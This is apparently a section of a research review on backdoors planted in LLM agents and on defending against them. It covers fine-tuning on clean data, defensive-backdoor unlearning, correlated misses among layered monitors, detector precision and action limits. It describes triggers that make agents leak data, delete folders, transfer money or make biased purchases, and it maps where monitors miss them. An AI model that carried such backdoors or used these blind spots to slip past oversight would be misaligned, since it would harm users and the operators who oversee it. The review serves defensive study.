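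### Further training on clean data

Developers often train a downloaded model further for their own tasks, which might overwrite a backdoor by accident but did not in the tests below. Boisvert and colleagues ran the first four tests, and the last comes from the ReAgent paper, *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*.

| Agent and type of training | Clean data | Attack success afterward |
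|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench, all weights | 1,000–5,000 airline and general tool-calling examples | Above 90% |
| τ-Bench, small set of added weights | 500 or 1,000 examples of the same kind | 100% |
| WebArena, all weights | The original training data without the poisoned examples | 100% |
| τ-Bench, reinforcement learning | 200 retail tasks | 99.6–99.7% |
| Database agent, fine-tuning | 1,000 or 3,000 chat conversations | 93–98% |

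The WebArena result is the strongest evidence because the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data. The first τ-Bench test was gentler, with a learning rate one-tenth of that used to plant the backdoor. The database agent trained on general conversations, which had little to do with its task.

Training on examples without the trigger gives the model little reason to change how it responds to the trigger. The reinforcement learning test had the same problem. It rewarded the agent for completing tasks, but the trigger never appeared during training, so the agent was never rewarded or penalized for leaking the customer's data in response to it. Over three passes through the data, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success barely changed. Boisvert and colleagues argue, plausibly, that such a reward cannot discourage the attack because the agent can leak the data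 and still complete the task. They propose rewarding individual steps instead, but this would have the same problem unless the training tasks happened to contain the trigger.

The ReAgent paper also tried pruning, which removed the 20% of parameters closest to zero. Between 69% and 99% of attacks still succeeded on the two open models tested.

### Installing a known backdoor and unlearning it

A defender who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor by training the model to respond normally when the trigger appears. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes a similar method for unknown triggers, in which the defender installs new backdoors with known triggers and then trains the model to respond normally to those triggers. The known and unknown backdoors clustered together in the model's internal representations, so removing the known ones could also remove the unknown ones.

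Other work on non-agent models supports this idea. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) reports that different triggers for the same task can change a model's internal state in very similar ways. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), defensively poisoning 1% of the training data brought attack success close to zero across several types of trigger.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each containing several backdoors triggered by sequences of three unusual words. Training a model to ignore one trigger often suppressed other backdoors. As a control, they trained the models on similar text without triggers. This had no such effect, so the models were not simply forgetting. But backdoors that made a model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived when the researchers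 removed other kinds.

In August 2026, Huang and colleagues tested the two-step method on agents, using four families of trigger. The agents all ran on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and did office, banking and everyday tasks.

| Trigger family | Where it appears | Values used |
|---|---|---|
| Location | System prompt | Reykjavik, Miaoli or Montebello |
| IP range | System prompt | Any address in one chosen range |
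| Language | User's request | French, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic |
| Register | User's request | Formal, bureaucratic wording |

The seven harmful actions included deleting a folder, emailing an outsider and transferring money. In each experiment, the researchers planted an original backdoor to stand in for the unknown one. They then installed a defensive backdoor with a different trigger and action, and removed it through unlearning.

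Huang and colleagues describe the defensive backdoor's response as benign, but in their experiments its actions came from the same list of harmful ones. An operator who copied this setup and stopped after the first step would have an agent with a new harmful backdoor.

### The four outcomes

Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments, and the defensive backdoor failed to install in 15 of them. The often-quoted 56% erasure figure refers to the other 100. The table shows the state of the original backdoor in those runs before any unlearning.

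| Outcome | What the original trigger did afterward | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | The agent neither recognized it reliably nor took the original action | 56 |
| Rerouted | The agent still recognized it but no longer took the original action | 19 |
| Partly survived | The agent took the original action in some runs | 10 |
| Persisted | The agent took the original action in at least half of runs | 15 |

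The researchers could measure recognition because they had trained the agents to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before the harmful action. In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger caused the defensive backdoor's action at least half the time. This also happened in some of the cases counted as erased, so those agents may not have been safe either.

The original backdoor never survived intact when both triggers came from the same family. For example, a defensive backdoor for French requests might erase one for Arabic requests or take it over. Triggers in the same family shared a recognition phrase, and Huang and colleagues think the second round of training attached a new action to that phrase. A defender could install one backdoor from each family, but would have to guess which families an attacker might use.

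The second step, unlearning, removed almost all the surviving backdoors. Huang and colleagues tested two versions. In the first, the agent learned to complete the user's task as if the trigger were not there. The original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and ordinary task success fell by about 4 percentage points. In the second, the agent learned to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action, and the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. In many of these runs, the first step had already disabled the original backdoor, so 21 of 22 is not the removal rate for backdoors that survived it.

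The retraining can also damage the agent. In a separate test of learning rates, two of seven backdoors installed at the default rate left the agent completing at most 4% of its ordinary tasks. Each setting had only one training run, so these failures may be due to chance, but an operator would need to check for this damage.

### Would it work on another attacker's backdoor?

Huang and colleagues do not report a control in which they trained the backdoored agents further on clean data alone. Results from Bouger's and Boisvert's teams suggest that clean training would have removed few of the backdoors, but a direct comparison would show how much the defensive backdoor contributed.

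A bigger concern is that the same procedure produced both the original and the defensive backdoors. In both, the agent announces a trigger, carries out an unrelated action and returns to the user's task. Unlearning one may teach the model to drop this pattern, which would also disable the other. A real attacker would have no reason to make the agent announce the trigger, so the method may work less well on a backdoor without that announcement.

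A smaller test by Huang and colleagues shows that a backdoor's durability can depend on how the attacker's training examples were written, even when the trigger and action stay the same. They took five backdoors that had survived the first step with success rates of 54–77% and planted them again, using examples written by a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the defensive backdoor erased four of the five.

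### Several backdoors in one model

An attacker can plant more than one backdoor. When Huang and colleagues put two to four in the same model, installing a defensive backdoor erased 28 of 78 (36%), compared with 56% for single backdoors. Most of the increase in survival came from backdoors that were rerouted or partly survived.

Unlearning still worked on most of the original backdoors. After the researchers unlearned only the defensive backdoor, the original ones succeeded less than 5% of the time in 19 of 21 tests. The researchers also tried an easier case, in which the defender knows one of the attacker's triggers and unlearns that backdoor directly. This removed the attacker's other backdoors in 52 of 60 tests. Unlearning the IP trigger was the least effective at removing other backdoors. In one model, a backdoor that transferred money after a French request still worked 100% of the time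 afterward.

An operator cannot tell whether the other backdoors are gone by checking only the known one. The known backdoor disappeared in all of these direct tests, including those in which another survived.

### Traces left inside the model

Huang and colleagues also used J-lens to examine an agent that had learned to transfer money when triggered by a certain IP address. J-lens estimates which words each layer makes the model more likely to write. Before the defense, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35. After the defense, the agent behaved normally on the same input and ordinary words dominated the last layers, but some trigger-related words remained among the ten strongest candidates.

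These traces do not necessarily mean that the backdoor could return. Trigger-related words were also prominent when the poisoned agent received a harmless IP address and behaved normally. The researchers set up J-lens with 64 to 160 examples from the backdoor and cleanup data, which may have made such words more likely to appear. A better test would train the cleaned agent on new tasks and check whether the original trigger works again.

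### Trigger locations still untested

Huang and colleagues did not test triggers in observations, in memory, in the agent's own plan or across several steps. Unlearning might also remove backdoors with these triggers, because it changes the weights and does not need to intercept the trigger. But in their experiments the trigger was present from the start of the run, and a backdoor triggered by a later search result may rely on different parts of the model.

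The web agents built by Boisvert and colleagues would be a good test, since they have observation triggers and run on models of similar size. Yang and colleagues' shopping agent would be a harder test because its backdoored action, buying Adidas sneakers, completes the user's task. The seven harmful actions in Huang and colleagues' study were all unrelated to the user's task. Unlearning a backdoor that deletes folders may do little to change which brand a shopping agent prefers.

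## Combining the checks

Unlearning removed most of the backdoors that Huang and colleagues planted, but they tested it only on triggers in the request and the system prompt. Other defenses leave different locations uncovered, so an operator may want to run several together. That helps only if one check catches what another misses and the combination rarely interrupts harmless work.

### Coverage by trigger location

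The table covers backdoors in the model's weights and includes only tests on agents that had one. "Detected" means that the defense caught most attacks, and "Missed" means that most got through. "Inferred" means that the result follows from what the defense reads or changes. "Untested" means that there is no test and the result cannot be inferred from the defense's design. Run monitors include detectors that read the whole run and monitors that inspect each tool call.

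| Trigger location | Output scores | Request filters | Tool-output screening | Isolation | Memory audits | Thought–action checks | Run monitors | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Missed | Missed | Inferred no | Inferred no | Inferred no | Detected | Untested | Removed |
| Deployment context | Untested | Inferred no | Inferred no | Inferred no | Inferred no | Inferred yes | Detected | Removed |
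| Observation | Missed | Inferred no | Missed | Inferred partly | Inferred no | Inferred partly | Untested | Untested |
| Memory | Untested | Inferred no | Inferred no | Inferred partly | Inferred partly | Inferred partly | Untested | Untested |
| The agent's own plan | Untested | Inferred no | Inferred no | Inferred no | Inferred no | Inferred partly | Untested | Untested |
| Several steps together | Untested | Inferred partly | Inferred partly | Inferred partly | Inferred partly | Inferred partly | Untested | Untested |

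Only eight of the 48 cells are based on a test, and none of those eight are in the last three rows. The table leaves out further training on clean data, which removed almost none of the backdoors, and the weight-based detector, which flagged nearly every agent task.

Fernandez Arias and colleagues reported early alarms on fragments in tool outputs, and MemAudit removed poisoned memory entries. These are two of the best results in earlier sections, but they do not count as detections here because the models were clean.

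Most of the "Inferred no" entries are based on which inputs a defense can read. The observation row matters most for a combined defense. Output scores and screening both failed against observation triggers, so covering them depends on isolation, thought–action checks and unlearning. Nobody has tested any of these three on a backdoored agent with an observation trigger. Isolation is rated only "partly" because it keeps the trigger from the planning model but not from the model that reads tool outputs.

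Gaps like these are common in agent security. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source paired an attack with a safeguard against it. Nobody had evaluated 382 of those pairs, and the reviewers rated protection as strong for only 32 of the other 278.

### An innocent cue and a plausible choice

The table doesn't show how obvious the harm was. When a defense detected or removed a backdoor, the backdoor usually made the agent delete data, upload private information or do something else the user had not requested. The main exception is ReAgent's test on a shopping agent, and some of its successes there may have come from flagging any brand the customer hadn't named.

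The hardest combination to detect is an ordinary cue in an observation or memory entry that triggers a harmful choice that still fits the user's request. Suppose a customer asks for white sneakers under $60, and the agent buys a $55 Adidas pair. The trigger could be the word "Adidas" in the search results or a saved note that the customer runs on weekends.

As earlier sections explained, an instruction remover would not remove either cue, isolation would still expose the model that reads the results, and the agent's thought and purchase would both match the request.

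Extra layers in a memory check may not help with the running note either. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* describes a check whose first layer looks for words such as "bypass" and "skip". The next layer labels each entry by source and gives it a taint value, which later layers use. Entries from the agent or the system get 0, those from tools get 0.4, and those from unknown sources get 1. If the agent wrote the running note after talking to the customer, the note would contain no suspicious words and get a taint value of 0.

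Several purchases together might reveal the bias. In the shopping-agent tests, the observation backdoor fired in 78% of runs, and an agent without it behaved the same way in 9%. An operator could make ten test purchases with Adidas among the results and raise an alarm if the agent buys Adidas at least five times. If the runs are independent, this would catch the backdoored agent about 99% of the time and flag the clean one about 0.1% of the time. An operator who didn't know the brand in advance could check eleven brands, and if each had the same 9% baseline, a clean agent would be flagged only about 1% of the time.

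Nobody has reported testing this on agents. The test purchases would have to contain the trigger, which is easy if the trigger is a popular brand but harder if it is a note about running. The operator would also need a clean model for comparison, because even a model without a backdoor can favor a brand.

### How misses and false alarms add up

Suppose an operator runs three checks that each miss 30% of attacks, and stops the agent if any of them raises an alarm. The combination misses $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, of attacks if the checks' misses are independent, but 30% if they all miss the same attacks.

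The second case is plausible. If 30% of attacks were biased purchases that no check can recognize, and every check caught everything else, each check would miss the same 30%. In a less extreme case, 20% of attacks are invisible to all three checks, and each check independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each still misses 30% on its own, but together they miss 20.2%. A fourth check of the same kind would barely help, because it would also miss the invisible 20%.

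*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the exact miss rate for two checks that examine the same input. If they miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of attacks, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two checks each have a 30% miss rate, both miss 9% of the time when their misses are uncorrelated and 19.5% of the time when the correlation is 0.5. A second check still helps if it blocks anything the first lets through, but correlation reduces the benefit.

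The miss rates also have to apply to the trigger location in question. A request filter that misses 30% of the triggers in requests misses every trigger that first appears in a search result, so it adds only false alarms for those attacks.

Three independent checks, each with a 5% false-positive rate, would together flag about 14% of clean runs. An operator could reduce that share by acting only when two or all three flag the same run. The table shows the results for these checks, assuming independence and an attack in one of every 10,000 runs.

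| When the operator stops the run | Attacks missed | Clean runs stopped | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any check raises an alarm | 2.7% | 14.3% | About 1,470 |
| At least two agree | 21.6% | 0.7% | About 92 |
| All three agree | 65.7% | 0.01% | About 4 |

Voting works only when several checks can detect the same attack. If only the memory audit can detect a trigger in a saved note, the request filter and the tool-output screen will not flag it. An operator who combines checks because they cover different locations therefore has to act on a single alarm and accept more interruptions.

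### Do different checks miss the same attacks?

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026; not the Yang who led the shopping-agent study) measured how often different checks on an agent's proposed actions miss the same actions. The test used 1,119 labeled actions, 560 of which a check should have blocked. The five checks were a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for patterns and four language models acting as judges.

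The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would have missed 1.1% together if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%. By the formula above, their misses had a correlation of about 0.43.

Using judges from different developers did not solve this. Yang also tested a DeepSeek model, and its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as the other judges' misses overlapped with each other. A judge from another developer is still less likely to share the agent's backdoor, but it may share other blind spots.

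A check's accuracy on its own did not predict how much it added to the others. Yang gave the rules extra patterns for cloud computing, which lowered their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new patterns caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. The original rules stopped 17 to 28 of the actions that three judges had let through, depending on the group, while a fourth judge stopped 0 to 13. These figures count a referral to a human as a miss.

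Some results change considerably depending on whether referrals to human review count as catches. One judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if they did and 9.8% if they did not. An operator should count referrals as catches only if someone will review them before the agent acts.

The low overlap between rules and judges may not hold in other settings. The rules did not target cloud and software infrastructure, and they missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a test set built around it. On a separate benchmark of risky shell commands, the overlap between rules and judges was about midway between independence and complete overlap. Even on the main data, Yang's statistical tests did not establish independence.

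These were also dangerous actions that a good judge should recognize, and no model had a planted backdoor. A rule and a judge would both allow an ordinary purchase of sneakers, so their misses would overlap completely in that case. All these rates could be worse against an attacker who knows the checks and plans how to get past them.

### When attacks are rare

Even a very accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. If a share $\pi$ of runs is attacked, the share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is

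$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Fernandez Arias and colleagues reported a 99.5% detection rate and a roughly 1% false-positive rate. If one run in 10,000 is attacked, a detector with those rates would have a precision of about 1%. An operator with 10,000 runs a day would investigate about 100 false alarms to find one attack.

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, applied this formula to prompt-injection detectors. In the eleven evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16–86% of the test samples, and none varied that share. Precision in such a test can be far higher than in normal use.

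They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from LlamaFirewall that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's goal. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked AgentDojo runs and 3.8% of clean ones. At those rates, its precision would be 32% if one run in 50 were attacked and about 0.2% if one in 10,000 were.

A detector's false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless work the agent does. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged 11.8% of ordinary clean runs but 38.7% of clean runs from a harder set. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 11.7% when all the clean runs were ordinary and 3.9% when they all came from the harder set. A shop that often sends customer data to delivery companies could therefore have a much higher false-alarm rate than the published one.

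### When a later check gets another chance

Because an agent's plans, retrieved memories and tool outputs carry over into later steps, a later check may find a trigger that an earlier one missed. Suppose a search result contains a nonsense word that activates the backdoor. If the agent copies that word into its plan, a filter on its plans could catch it even if nobody screened the search result.

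The later check has to run before the harm occurs, and Pallakonda and colleagues' date-triggered agents usually gave no warning before the malicious upload.

Copying is also less useful when the trigger is an ordinary word. "Adidas" looks as harmless in a plan as it did in the search results. The same filter would probably miss it in both places, so the two checks would not be independent. A useful second check would look for something else, such as a brand preference that the customer never expressed.

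An agent does not always copy a trigger into what it writes. It can respond to the system date without mentioning it, or summarize a web page in words that no longer contain the trigger. An operator cannot tell how often a copy will provide another opportunity to detect the trigger, because the persistence figures from Feng and colleagues do not measure copying.

An earlier check can also make a later one less effective. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* points out that checks usually run in sequence, so a check that changes the text changes what the next one receives. For example, if an instruction remover deletes most of an injection string, an injection detector that runs after it has less evidence to work with.

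### Layered defenses tested so far

Researchers have run several checks together on an agent with a backdoored model in only a few tests, none of which covered all six trigger locations. Combining checks helped in Pallakonda and colleagues' two-stage monitor and in ReAgent, the defense from *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*. But LlamaFirewall, which combines several filters, stopped almost none of the attacks in the main tests by Boisvert and colleagues.

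Tests on memory poisoning show why the independence of checks needs to be measured. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a defense that examines both the agent's input and its output, and argues that an attacker would have to evade "several independent checks". But the results from *MemPoison*, which used clean models, suggest that memory checks can overlap.

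In that benchmark, attacks spread over several memory entries succeeded 51.73% of the time without a defense, 22.54% with a consistency check, and 17.04% with a source-reliability check. If the two checks worked independently, using both would reduce the rate to about 7.4%. The benchmark's combined defense used both checks and a third filter, but 11.64% of attacks still succeeded.

*Simulation Study on the Proposed Multi-Agent Backdoor Detection System* (Arai, 2026) describes a system that combines a check for known trigger phrases with checks on the agent's reasoning, its data transfers and the places it contacts. Arai reports that, in a simulation of ten scenarios, the system detected all five attacks and raised no false alarms.

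All five triggers were in the text of the task, and none were in tool outputs, memory entries or the agent's own plan. Three were marked code words, and the other two were phrases about urgency or an executive override. The attack that Arai calls "distributed" also began with a code word in the task, and the system blocked it at the first agent.

Every attack produced the same five warnings, including one for sending sensitive data and one for contacting a suspicious address. The results therefore cannot show how often one check catches what another misses, although the paper describes the checks as independent detection mechanisms. The attacks were also conspicuous. A trigger phrase alone did not cause a block, and one harmless task containing "urgent priority" went through.

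It is unclear whether these runs used a language model. The paper names models for the agents and the auditor, but reports an average running time of 0.00 milliseconds for both the task and the audit. A language model takes longer than that to write one word. Scripted agents would explain the times and the identical warnings, and Arai lists integration with "actual LLM frameworks" as future work.

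Even if every run was genuine, five attacks are too few to establish perfect detection. At the 95% confidence level, catching all five is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 48%, and raising no false alarms in five harmless runs is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 52%. Arai calls the results preliminary, which describes them better than the paper's claim of "production-ready accuracy".

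### Limits on what the agent may do

Limits on an agent's actions do not depend on finding the trigger. An operator can withhold tools the agent does not need, restrict where it may send data, and require a person to confirm steps that cannot be undone. If the agent cannot contact an unknown server, a backdoor cannot use that server to steal data, whether the trigger is a date, a web page or a saved note.

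Such limits should stop several of the attacks described earlier. Boisvert and colleagues' agents sent customer data to the attacker's server, which would not be on a shop's list of approved destinations. Huang and colleagues' agents deleted folders and transferred money, actions the user could refuse if the agent had to ask for confirmation. These are inferences, since neither team reported testing such limits.

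A list of approved tools may not be enough by itself, since a backdoored agent can leak data through ordinary-looking searches. Zhang and Pei, who built such agents, suggest allowing searches only on approved sites, limiting how much data each tool can send, and flagging search terms that come from the user's stored information. They also suggest requiring explicit permission before an agent that has read private memory can contact an outside service. They leave these ideas to future work and did not test them.

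Permissions can also expire during a task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* recommends removing an agent's access to tools and memory as soon as it finishes the part of the task that needs them. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of memory attacks and defenses, describes a stricter limit that lets the agent list the names of stored facts but not retrieve their contents. That should block a trigger in the contents of a memory entry, but it would also prevent the shopping agent from retrieving the customer's shoe size.

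These limits cannot prevent harm from actions the agent is allowed to take. A shopping agent needs permission to buy shoes, and a customer who asked for sneakers will probably approve an Adidas pair that fits the budget. A spending limit caps the loss from each purchase but does not remove the bias toward Adidas. Similarly, a list of approved translation tools would not stop the Thought-Attack agent from choosing the attacker's tool if that tool were on the list.

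How well confirmation works depends on what the person can check. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that an agent can give a misleading reason for an action or divide a dangerous task into harmless-looking steps. A confirmation screen should therefore show the actual recipient, amount or file, not just the agent's explanation. In the sneaker example, it could also list the rejected alternatives to help the customer notice a poor choice.

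### Cost and delay

Language-model checks can use much more computing time than reading a run once would. AlignmentCheck reviews each action together with all the steps before it, so for a run of 14 equally long steps, it would process 105 steps' worth of text, or 7.5 times the length of the run. Storing intermediate results can reduce the computing time spent on rereading.

Yang's main set of judge tests used 26.3 million input tokens in 642 calls, or about 41,000 tokens per call. Many calls covered ten actions, and Yang ran the judges through a coding assistant that added its own text. A purpose-built judge should need fewer tokens, but an operator would still pay for them on every run, including the thousands with no attack.

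Operators can save money by running cheap checks first. The defense in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* starts with keyword rules and uses a language model when the rules are inconclusive. But the first check may clear an attack before the better one examines it. If two checks each miss 30% of attacks independently, and the second reviews only what the first flags, together they miss 51%. Running both on everything and acting on either alarm would reduce that to 9%, but it would cost more and cause more false alarms.

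The checks that use the most time or compute make most sense just before an action that the user cannot reverse. For example, an agent shopping for sneakers can usually search without waiting for a check, since a bad search does little harm, and then pause for a full review before it pays. A monitor that only reads the run can work while the agent continues searching. A filter that deletes or rewrites text has to finish before the agent reads the result, so it adds a delay each time.
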